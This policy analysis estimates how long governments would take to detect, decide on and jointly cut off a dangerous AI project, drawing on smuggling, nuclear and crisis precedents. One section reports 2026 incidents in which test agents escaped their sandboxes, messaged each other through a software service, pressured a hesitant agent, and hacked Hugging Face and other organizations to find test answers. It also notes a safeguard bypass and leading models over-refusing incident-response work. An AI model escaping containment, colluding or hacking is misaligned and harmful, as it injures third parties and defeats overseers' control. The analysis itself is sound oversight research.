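The authors had different intuitions about covert projects and say they are substantially uncertain. Some readers of the announcement think the plan tracks the wrong thing. One argues that researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, after which watching giant data centers would achieve little. Another replies that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, a small laboratory is unlikely to discover such an algorithm, but the question is far from settled.

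Another objection is that governments can hide more than companies can. One reader, who favors dismantling the chip supply chain altogether, gives espionage a better than 70% chance of exposing a covert project if that happened, but doesn't estimate how long it would take. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* also describes a concern behind Plan A that if production of consumer hardware grew to about twice its current level, somebody could gather enough of it for AI training without attracting attention. Plan A's suggested remedies are capping sales or redesigning the chips.

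### How late smuggling comes to light

Plan A assumes declarations and inspectors, but foreign suppliers today have neither in a country that doesn't want to be watched. Chip smuggling gives some idea of how well they can monitor such a country without them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about 3% of the world's stock, three times the share that each side should be able to rule out under Plan A.

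Public allegations account for nearly 300,000 diverted chips. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. This figure is an informed guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. When investigators catch a repeat smuggler, they often learn about earlier shipments.

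In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China since April, so the overall trade became public within about three months. Individual schemes took longer to become public. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted equipment through a front company, and that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI notes a long gap between the US government's hold on shipments to the front company and the public indictment, so officials evidently suspected something well before the public did. The dates in these cases are more certain than the dollar totals.

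C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It published its findings in September 2026, eight to 14 months after the purchases (C4ADS 2026). In the same report, it traced 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, the oldest of which took place more than two and a half years before publication.

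Publication dates can overstate the delay, since an intelligence agency may have known earlier and kept quiet. They can also understate it, because undiscovered shipments don't appear in the data. The think tank IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power without the other country's cooperation, which suggests that current methods are inadequate.

### Deadlines for nuclear inspectors

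The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. For each kind of material, it sets a "timeliness goal" for how quickly it must notice a theft or diversion, based on how long a state would need to make the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
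| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The closer the material is to a weapon, the more often inspectors have to check it. Even so, a state with plutonium metal could finish the weapon parts weeks before the one-month goal ran out. The goals also apply only to material that inspectors already know about, and hidden sites can take much longer to find. Iran told the IAEA in September 2009 about its underground enrichment plant at Fordow, which by its own account it had begun building about two years earlier.

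In arms control, detection must also leave time to respond. American officials judged verification of START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, by a standard that the negotiator Paul Nitze had set out for an earlier missile treaty. Verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it. Meeting that standard requires somebody to collect the information, somebody to judge whether it matters, and a countermeasure that is ready to use.

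Satellites and inspectors counted missiles and launchers for START. Deciding whether a discrepancy mattered was a separate job, because a few extra missiles would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads. American submarines at sea already served as a countermeasure, since they could strike back no matter what the Soviet Union had hidden. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made a similar argument for New START in 2010, that Russia could gain little by cheating, partly because enough American forces would survive an attack.

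For AI, collection is the most advanced of these tasks. Analysts can establish fairly quickly that 5,000 chips are missing from the records, but someone still has to decide whether the cause is a bookkeeping error or the start of a covert project. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can show a missile launch, whereas the warning of a dangerous AI might come from a panel of experts known for disagreeing with each other. Kokotajlo replied to the review without disputing this point. Leaders who expect such a disagreement may wait for more evidence, and that wait adds to the detection time just as the search for chips does.

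A supply cutoff would also take effect more slowly than the countermeasure in Plan A, which would place new data centers where the rival could destroy them. Detection therefore has to come correspondingly earlier. In the invented example at the start, deciding on the cutoff, coordinating it and waiting for it to take effect took 20 months when each stage began only after the previous one ended. The ten doublings of the 18-month takeoff take about 19 months. On those numbers, even immediate detection would be too late unless some of the stages overlapped.

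### Why software is harder to inspect than uranium

An IAEA inspector can weigh the plutonium in a store and compare the result with the records. If somebody has taken eight kilograms, the amount the agency treats as enough for one bomb, the inspector will find eight kilograms missing. Stealing an AI model leaves no such shortfall because the thief takes only a copy, and although inspectors can count the chips that run the model, they can't count the copies.

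The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also changes little from year to year, while the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling as software improves. If software efficiency doubled every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 12,500 in three years, only slightly more than Plan A's first reporting threshold, and about 3,100 in five. A threshold that is safe when governments agree on it could become too high before they finish checking the first declarations.

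The IAEA bases its deadlines on how long it takes to turn nuclear material into a weapon, and nobody knows the equivalent time for AI. Quarterly inspections would give several warnings during the 18-month takeoff, but annual inspections could miss an entire takeoff at the top of Forethought's range. Inspectors would have to choose an interval before knowing how fast the takeoff would be.

Inspectors could monitor software continuously through devices attached to the chips, so they wouldn't have to wait for the next visit. Alexander expects suitable monitoring technology to take one to two years to prepare. Using it would require the data center owner's cooperation, or a government able to compel it, and people would still have to judge whether the recorded activity was dangerous.

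### A range for each case

A supplier government would plausibly take three to 18 months to learn of a foreign project's dangerous development after it starts. The lower end matches the time it took for the 2025 smuggling trade to become public. The upper end allows a year for acceleration to stand out from steady growth and another six months for secrecy and disagreement among experts. The smuggling dates are measured, but they concern missing chips, so applying them to a hidden capability is a judgment. The 18-month limit is also a judgment, and a well-hidden project could exceed it.

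A government dealing with a company on its own soil can demand documents, send inspectors and question staff. Two weeks to seven months is a fair range for how long it would take to notice. Two weeks is roughly California's deadline for reporting an incident, and GPT-4 existed for seven months before its release. Using these intervals as limits is again a judgment. The lower limit assumes that the company notices the problem at once and reports it, and the upper limit assumes that the next secret model stays secret no longer than GPT-4 did. Neither limit would apply if a system escaped control without its own developers noticing.

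In the 18-month takeoff, a supplier government would have missed one of the ten doublings if it noticed after three months, and nine if it noticed after 18 months. A host government that noticed after seven months would have missed between two and three.

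## How long do governments take to decide on drastic measures?

Decision time here means the time from a credible warning that an AI project is dangerous to a single government's binding order to stop it, before any coordination with other governments. No government is publicly known to have cut off an AI project's chips or electricity because the AI had become dangerous, so most of the evidence comes from other emergencies.

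### From warning to order

| Case | Credible warning | Binding decision | Time taken | Existing legal authority | Visible harm at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US air traffic grounded | September 11, 2001, 8:28 a.m. | Same day, about 9:45 a.m. | About 75 minutes | Yes, aviation safety law | Three planes had hit buildings |
| Naval quarantine of Cuba | October 14, 1962 | October 23, 1962 | 9 days | Partly; a blockade could count as an act of war | None |
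| US bank rescue | September 15, 2008 | October 3, 2008 | 18 days | No, Congress had to pass a law | Failing banks, falling markets |
| COVID-19 lockdown, Italy | January 30, 2020 | March 9, 2020 | 39 days | Yes, an emergency decree two weeks old | More than 400 deaths |
| COVID-19 lockdown, France | January 30, 2020 | March 16, 2020 | 46 days | Partly; a new law followed a week later | About 150 deaths |
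| COVID-19 lockdown, Britain | January 30, 2020 | March 23, 2020 | 53 days | Yes, a 1984 public health law | More than 300 deaths |
| COVID-19 lockdown, New Zealand | January 30, 2020 | March 23, 2020 | 53 days | Partly; a court later ruled the first nine days unlawful | About 100 cases, no deaths |
| Two Anthropic models suspended | June 11, 2026 | June 12, 2026 | About a day | Yes, but lawyers dispute it | None |

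At 8:28 on September 11, 2001, controllers in Boston told the national command center of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, that they believed hijackers had taken an airliner, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense*. Planes hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 and 9:03. The head of the FAA stopped all takeoffs nationwide at 9:26, AINonline (2007) reports, which left about 4,500 aircraft in the air. At 9:42 the command center learned from television that a plane had struck the Pentagon, and its operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport, which nobody had ever ordered before.

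In the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites on October 14, and President Kennedy heard about them two days later. According to the JFK Library, he and his advisers considered two main options: an air strike and invasion, or a naval quarantine to keep more weapons from reaching the island. Kennedy signed the quarantine order at 7 p.m. on October 23, and it took effect at 10 the next morning. The navy could start so soon because its ships had started moving into position before Kennedy announced the plan, as the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962* describes.

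The count for the bank rescue starts when the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy and ends when President Bush signed a law that let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion to support the financial system. For COVID-19, it starts when the World Health Organization declared an international emergency and ends when each government announced that people had to stay at home.

### What separated hours from weeks

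On September 11, almost everything favored a quick decision to ground flights. The harm was visible on television, the FAA already had legal responsibility for air safety, the planes could take off again later, and one official could give the order without a vote.

Governments can act faster when they already have the legal authority, as the 2008 financial crisis shows. The Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion one day after Lehman's bankruptcy, under a law from the 1930s. The Treasury had no such authority for its own rescue plan, and getting it from Congress took another two and a half weeks. The House of Representatives voted the plan down on September 29, and stock prices plunged the same day. The plunge helped change votes, and the House passed a revised version four days later.

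Kennedy decided before there was any visible harm. He had clear photographs, the authority to make the final decision himself, and an option he could reverse, since the navy could let ships through again but nobody could undo an air strike. He called the measure a quarantine because other countries could have taken the word "blockade" as an act of war. Secrecy also helped. *TWE Remembers*, a history by the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the first week of the crisis took place out of public view, so Kennedy and his advisers could compare their options before they had to defend one.

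Lockdowns took longer, even though most of the governments had at least some of the legal powers they needed. A lockdown is reversible in principle, but it is extremely expensive while it lasts, and in February 2020 most European countries had few known cases to justify the expense. New Zealand announced its lockdown on the same day as Britain, before any New Zealander had died of Covid-19. Its government had watched hospitals fill up in Italy, and that harm abroad helped persuade it to act, as harm at home had helped persuade other governments.

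We can't say how many days each condition saves, because there are so few cases and several conditions change at once. Still, the comparison suggests which ones an AI emergency would lack. Visible harm is the least dependable, because a model may become dangerous long before it hurts anyone. Reversibility looks more dependable, because a government that stops exports of chipmaking machines can resume them, and a data center that loses power can usually start up again. In the meantime, though, the project's customers would suffer, and foreign buyers of the machines might start looking for other suppliers.

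### Warnings that led nowhere

All eight cases in the table ended in a decision, so they are a misleading sample of how governments respond to warnings. A warning that nobody acts on has no decision date and is left out. If there were eight other warnings, equally credible and serious, that never led to an order, the median decision time for all sixteen would lie between 53 days, the longest time in the table, and never.

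The FAA missed a chance to warn pilots nationwide on September 11. Within minutes of the second crash, the operations manager at its Boston center had his controllers tell pilots in their region to tighten cockpit security. Boston asked the national command center to send the same alert to all aircraft, but the 9/11 Commission staff found no evidence that the command center passed on the request. Hijackers seized a fourth plane, United 93, at 9:28, more than 20 minutes after the second crash. An airline dispatcher had by then sent its pilots a warning on his own initiative, so the official alert might not have saved them. But sending it would have taken little effort, and the same command center grounded the whole country's air traffic less than an hour later.

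The procedures in force on September 11, 2001 were slow by design. To get help from the military, controllers had to go through their supervisors, FAA headquarters, the Pentagon and the defense secretary's office. Some of the fastest steps happened because people bypassed this chain. The Boston center called the air defense unit directly, and the general in charge told a subordinate to "go ahead and scramble the airplanes, and we'd get permission later". A manager in New York tried to report the second hijacking to the regional managers, but they were discussing the first one and refused to be disturbed.

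The choice of starting date can also make a government look quick. Kennedy took nine days from the photographs, but about two months from August, when the CIA's director began to suspect that the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba. The 2008 rescue took 18 days from Lehman's bankruptcy, but more than six months from the near-collapse of Bear Stearns, another investment bank, in March. Early warnings look credible mainly after they prove right. To save those months, officials dealing with AI would have to act on warnings like the CIA director's.

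### One day in June 2026

The US government has shown that it can take an AI system off the market within about a day. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-use version of its Mythos model with safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a way around the safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. They sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who spoke with him the same day.

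Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at 1 p.m. on June 12, the government told Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 down within 90 minutes. Anthropic argued that the flaw was minor and that other models had it too. Toward evening, Anthropic received a letter placing both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched the models off for everyone.

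Most of the conditions for a fast decision were present. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted at President Trump's direction, so there was one decision-maker. The legal tool already existed. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the order's likely basis as a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company in a private letter that it needs a license. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies that sell to China. One legal expert told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", but Anthropic obeyed within hours, and a court challenge would have taken far longer.

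The order was also formally easy to reverse, but lifting it took 18 days. Although one leader could impose the controls, several agencies had to approve the release. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where the National Security Agency and the government's center for AI standards rejected their first fixes. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on June 30.

This precedent is weaker than it seems, partly because officials were already dealing with the issue before June 11. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, and Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times without hearing an objection. Counting from Mythos's debut in April, the decision took about two months. The order also did less than a shutdown would. It kept people from using two finished models, but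 its reported terms did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. Export controls are even less effective against a secret model that only a company's American staff use.

### The response to the 2026 agent incidents

A month later, the same government faced a more alarming event and responded much more slowly. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability in isolated environments that should have had no open internet access. The agents escaped through an internal service for installing software, which they also used to leave each other messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access to May 26. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't recognize its significance. From July 10 to 12, the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for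 answers to their test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19, traced the attack to its models the next day and said so publicly on July 21.

This led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations, starting in April. Someone had mistakenly left the test machines connected to the internet, so the models hadn't needed to escape. Anthropic began its review on July 23, halted all its hacking tests that day, found the three incidents the next day and published them on July 30. The two victims it could reach hadn't noticed the break-ins. More than three months had passed since the earliest incidents, which is within the detection range estimated above for a host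 government.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days after OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI says its models attacked Hugging Face | 0 |
| July 31 | Members of the US House ask OpenAI for a briefing | 10 |
| September 30 | An investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) becomes public | 71 |
| October 14 | The FTC sends subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | 85 |
| By October 14 | The EU's AI Office sends both companies requests for information | At most 85 |
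| December 6 | The European Commission is still assessing the replies | 138 |

The earliest dated federal inquiry was a July 31 briefing request from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) and Republican colleagues. On August 10, 29 members of Congress demanded the logs of the incident. Neither request was binding on OpenAI. OpenAI replied on August 31, but Representative Casar's office, which led the demand for the logs, called the reply insufficient because it did not include them. A Senate subcommittee had opened its own investigation by September 10.

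The subpoenas were the first known formal act in the United States. The FTC had begun investigating sometime during the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, so officials started work earlier than the dates in the table suggest. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and requests documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC is looking for violations of consumer protection law, which is far from deciding whether a company should be allowed to keep training a model that breaks out of its test environment.

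In Europe, the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, so it could not have used them in July. It first looked at documents OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over voluntarily, judged them insufficient and then sent its requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By early December it had not opened a formal case. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission might open one that month or in January. One difficulty is that the EU's AI Act exempts research, and both companies were running tests. The Commission could argue that they had failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but legal experts doubt that the law reaches that far.

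More than four months after the disclosures, then, the EU had not decided whether its law applied, and the FTC had announced no findings. No order to stop or limit the kind of testing that led to the break-ins had become public on either side of the Atlantic. Companies could still choose whether to submit new models for a government review before release. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in mid-September, as Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?*

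By the time officials heard of the attack, OpenAI had halted the tests, and it soon locked away the model that had done most of the damage. That left nothing to switch off, so investigators had time to be thorough. An AI that was still spreading would have put them under more pressure, so a government might act faster in an emergency. But the case does show what happens when a dangerous capability has come to light and the immediate harm has stopped. After 138 days, slightly more than one doubling of the time horizon on METR's trend, the Commission had still not opened a case.

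The companies made their own decisions in hours or days. Now, when OpenAI's monitoring system flags an agent that appears to be doing something dangerous, staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face attack. A government would still depend on the company's judgment and honesty.

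### Would capable AI speed decisions up?

Better AI could shorten the time governments need to find out what happened before they decide. Hugging Face's own AI agents helped detect the attack. OpenAI (2026) wrote on the day of its disclosure that when it got in touch, Hugging Face's security team was already using open-source models to contain the damage and reconstruct events. But five US senators wrote in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026) that Hugging Face had to rely on a Chinese model because leading American ones refused too many of the requests involved in investigating an attack.

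Yet little of the delay that followed came from a shortage of facts. OpenAI published the basic story on July 21 and a technical report on August 26, and the subpoenas went out seven weeks after that. An AI adviser could have summarized the report in minutes, but it couldn't have settled whether the AI Act covers research or given a regulator new powers. Better technical advice might even have slowed the government down in June. Cybersecurity experts wrote afterward that other leading models shared the flaw Amazon had found, and officials might have waited if they had known this.

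AI could also slow a decision by persuading officials not to act. There is no sign that this happened in these cases, but the Hugging Face attack suggests a related risk for governments that use AI advisers, because the agents easily swayed one another. One agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorized harm to a real company's systems, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on their message board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. If an AI adviser had the same weakness, a system facing shutdown might try to persuade the adviser instead of the minister.

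The evidence on economic dependence is stronger, though mixed. Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent* (2026) reports that businesses had to scramble for alternatives when Fable 5 went offline. The five senators warned that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the order. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is easy, because shutting a system down hurts competitiveness and disrupts operations.

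None of this prevented the June order. Anthropic was worth $965 billion, and Amazon raised the alarm despite having invested at least $13 billion in it. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and customers could go back to the models they had used the week before. A hospital network or tax office that had relied on a model for two years could not switch back so easily, and it would tell a minister so before any order was signed. Dependence therefore seems likely to delay decisions by more time than better advice saves, unless governments keep a fallback for essential services.

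### How much time the decision adds

A reasonable range for a host government is one day to six months. The lower limit comes from the June order and requires a leader who already wants to act, a law that seems to fit and a company that obeys. The upper limit is a judgment, set somewhat above the four and a half months that the Commission had spent without opening a case. A government that had to pass a new law first could easily take longer.

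A supplier government deciding whether to cut off a foreign project would need about a week at best. The closest parallel is the Cuban crisis, in which Kennedy also had to weigh how a foreign power might retaliate. He signed the quarantine proclamation eight days after analysts identified the missiles. Six months is again a plausible upper limit for one government acting alone. As with detection, these limits exclude governments that never decide.

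In the 18-month takeoff, a host government that noticed after two weeks and decided in a day would act before effective compute had grown by a fifth. If it took seven months to notice and six to decide, the project's effective compute would have grown about 47-fold. A supplier government at the slow end of the ranges for noticing and deciding would decide after 24 months, about five months after the ten doublings had ended. The fastest takeoff considered above would end before a government could finish six months of deliberation, even if officials had noticed the danger on the first day.

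## How long does it take supplier countries to act together?

A supplier government that decides on a cutoff usually needs other supplier countries to join, or the project can buy from them. The best-documented attempt to recruit such partners is the American campaign against sales of chipmaking machines to China, which took four to 15 months, depending on what counts as the end.

### Who has to agree

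Every step in making an AI chip is necessary, so a coalition can stop the supply by controlling just one of them, as long as every country able to perform that step takes part.

| Input | Main suppliers outside China | Governments that would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Fabrication of leading AI chips | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
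| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) printing machines, for the most advanced chips | ASML | Netherlands |
| Deep ultraviolet (DUV) printing machines, an older type | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Netherlands, Japan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that because these lists are so short, halting chip production would be easier than most people expect. It estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain.

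But a short list also gives each government on it a veto. If the Netherlands refuses to stop exporting EUV machines, no other country can stop those exports. The coalition could restrict a different step in chip production, but the effect would change. A Taiwanese export ban would cut off finished chips, whereas a Dutch one would only keep factories from adding or replacing machines.

A country that doesn't join the cutoff can also help the project replace what others withhold. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that China alone would have needed decades to replace the American machines it lost access to in 2022. With Dutch or Japanese help, it might have needed only a year or two.

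### The campaign of 2022 and 2023

On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It had consulted its allies but acted without them. CSIS gives two reasons: Chinese chipmakers were already buying machines as fast as they could, and the US government wanted to show that it would bear the costs first.

The Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the US in restricting chip exports to China at a meeting on January 27, 2023, according to Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023). Silicon UK's *Japan Joins US, Netherlands, In Chip Export Restrictions To China* reports that they did not announce the deal because they wanted to avoid provoking China. Some officials told CSIS that it was more of an "understanding", with details still to settle. Each country then had to write the restrictions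 into its own regulations.

| Date | Step | Days since the US rules |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | The United States announces its rules | 0 |
| January 27, 2023 | The Netherlands and Japan agree to join | 112 |
| March 8, 2023 | The Dutch government announces its controls | 152 |
| March 31, 2023 | Japan announces controls on 23 types of equipment | 175 |
| July 23, 2023 | Japan's rules take effect | 289 |
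| September 1, 2023 | The Dutch rules take effect | 329 |
| January 1, 2024 | Temporary Dutch licenses for restricted machines have run out | 451 |

Reaching the agreement took less than four months. Japan then took almost six months to turn it into law and the Netherlands took about seven, so two thirds of the Dutch delay came after the government had agreed. Even then, ASML had licenses to keep delivering restricted machines until the end of the year.

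A coalition starting from nothing would probably need longer. Thubron's *Netherlands and Japan agree to restrict export of chipmaking tools to China* reports that the January deal ended two years of negotiations. The Dutch had already stopped licensing EUV exports to China in 2019.

Chinese chipmakers used the time to buy machines. Shortly after the deal, ASML said it expected no material effect on its 2023 forecasts, according to Silicon UK's *Japan, Netherlands ‘Join US China Chip Sanctions’*. China's share of ASML's machine sales then rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 24% in the second and 46% in the third. ASML attributed the rise mainly to a backlog of earlier orders, many of them for factories that make less advanced chips, so not all of it was stockpiling.

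### The gaps that remained

American, Dutch and Japanese rules still differ more than four years after the United States introduced its own. American companies may not service machines in China's advanced chip factories, but the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. These machines need constant maintenance and new parts. Some experts think they would stop working within a year without servicing, but ChinaTalk is doubtful, because the engineers who service them are mostly Chinese and could keep doing so for a new employer.

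The Dutch rules also left out some older DUV machines. China still accounted for nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

Members of Congress introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act) in April 2026 to close both gaps. The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, after which the United States would impose its own on their companies. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if they certified that the extension was worth the risk of further stockpiling.

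A House committee approved the bill within three weeks of its introduction, but after eight months it was still not law. If it became law on January 1, 2027, the deadline would fall at the end of May, or at the end of August with the extension. The fastest takeoff considered above would end before even the earlier deadline.

### Acting without the allies' consent

The MATCH Act relies on the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. A factory in Taiwan may use American machines and software to make a chip. If the rule covers that chip and its buyer, the factory needs an American license to sell it, even if the chip never enters the United States. A company that sells without a license risks fines, seizure of its assets and loss of access to American technology. Nearly all advanced chip factories use American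 equipment, so few can ignore these penalties.

The October 2022 rules, which applied this to AI chips, took effect in stages over two weeks. Taiwan promised "very firm" controls, according to *US restricts GPU sales to China*, an analysis from that month. Within five days of the announcement, ASML told its American employees to stop servicing Chinese customers. Coordination on finished chips took days or weeks, while the Dutch controls on chipmaking machines took 11 months.

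The rule is also useful as a threat. In December 2024, the Commerce Department extended it to more foreign chipmaking equipment but exempted Japan and the Netherlands. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) reported that officials expected both countries to announce related controls in exchange.

Allies can resist a cutoff, however. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. European governments told their companies to continue, and Reagan lifted the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk considers similar resistance unlikely now, because Europe saw the pipeline as vital to its energy security, while selling machines to China mainly benefits a few companies.

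The Dutch response to the MATCH Act has nevertheless been hostile. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). In early December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026). Lobbying against a bill is much milder than ordering ASML to break American law. But if the Dutch gave that order, the United States would have to punish the only company that makes the EUV machines its own chip supply depends on.

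### Would the cutoff last?

A chip shortage takes time to develop, so suppliers have to keep refusing to sell. The United States changed its policy on selling AI chips to China several times in two years.

| Date | Change in US policy | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which limits AI chip exports worldwide | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Tighter |
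| May 2025 | It scraps the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | It lets H20 sales resume, and later adds a 15% fee | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell China the more powerful H200, with 25% going to the government | Looser |
| November 2026 | The administration restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centers | Tighter |

Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the H20 halt lasted three months and was reversed after intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. A project with a few months' supply of chips could have waited out the halt. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the latest tightening came amid divisions within the administration and in the week of Trump's planned visit to China. It may therefore not be permanent either.

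Sales can also take a long time to resume. In July 2026, seven months after Trump's announcement, a US official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, but China was itself limiting imports, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), which a project desperate for chips would have no reason to do.

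These reversals are weaker evidence about a cutoff in an AI emergency, because trade and commercial interests drove them and a government that feared a particular project might be more determined. The controls on chipmaking machines have also lasted longer than those on chips. Still, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and argues that it makes planning hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. A Dutch government that gave up a large share of ASML's revenue would want to know that the United States wouldn't resume its own sales a few months later.

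### When the leading project is American

Supplier countries would find it hardest to act together against a project in the United States, which normally organizes these coalitions. If the American government wanted to stop the project, it could do so without foreign help. Foreign suppliers would matter mainly if the government refused to stop it, and they would then be acting against its wishes.

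Taiwan could do the most by itself, because TSMC makes most of the leading American AI chips. But Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons and for help against a Chinese attack. TSMC also has a factory in Arizona, where a Taiwanese export ban might not stop production.

South Korea could withhold most high-bandwidth memory, but the American company Micron would still produce some. Japan supplies chipmaking machines and materials. Both countries rely on American military protection.

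The Netherlands could stop ASML from delivering and servicing its machines. The cutoff would affect American AI companies quickly only if it included the machines at TSMC, which also make chips for the rest of the world. The United States could retaliate by withholding the light sources that ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego.

No group of foreign suppliers is publicly known to have cut off an American AI project. The pipeline dispute shows that allies can defy Washington together, but they did so to protect their own trade, and a chip cutoff would require them to give up trade.

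The Arab oil embargo of 1973 is a closer precedent. Eleven days after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, Arab oil producers agreed to cut production, and within three more days Saudi Arabia stopped shipments to the United States. The producers already had a joint organization and a shared political aim. The chip-supplying countries have no comparable organization that excludes the United States.

China has shown how quickly a supplier can act alone. In December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics, one day after the US extended its foreign direct product rule. But China would have an obvious interest in slowing an American AI project whether or not the project was dangerous, so other suppliers might hesitate to join a Chinese cutoff.

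### A range for coordination

If the project is outside the United States and Washington leads the coalition, a reasonable estimate is that supplier countries would take two weeks to 15 months to act together. The lower limit is for finished chips and relies on the foreign direct product rule. The upper limit is for chipmaking machines and matches the time from the American rules to the end of the temporary Dutch licenses. An emergency could speed up the legal work, but a coalition without years of earlier talks could take longer.

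If supplier countries agreed to act against an American project, a rough guess is that they would take four months to two years. The lower figure is about how long the Dutch and Japanese took to join the American controls, and the upper figure is how long the negotiations lasted before their deal. It seems more likely that no coalition would form. A host government acting on its own soil would need almost no time to coordinate, unless the system was also running abroad.

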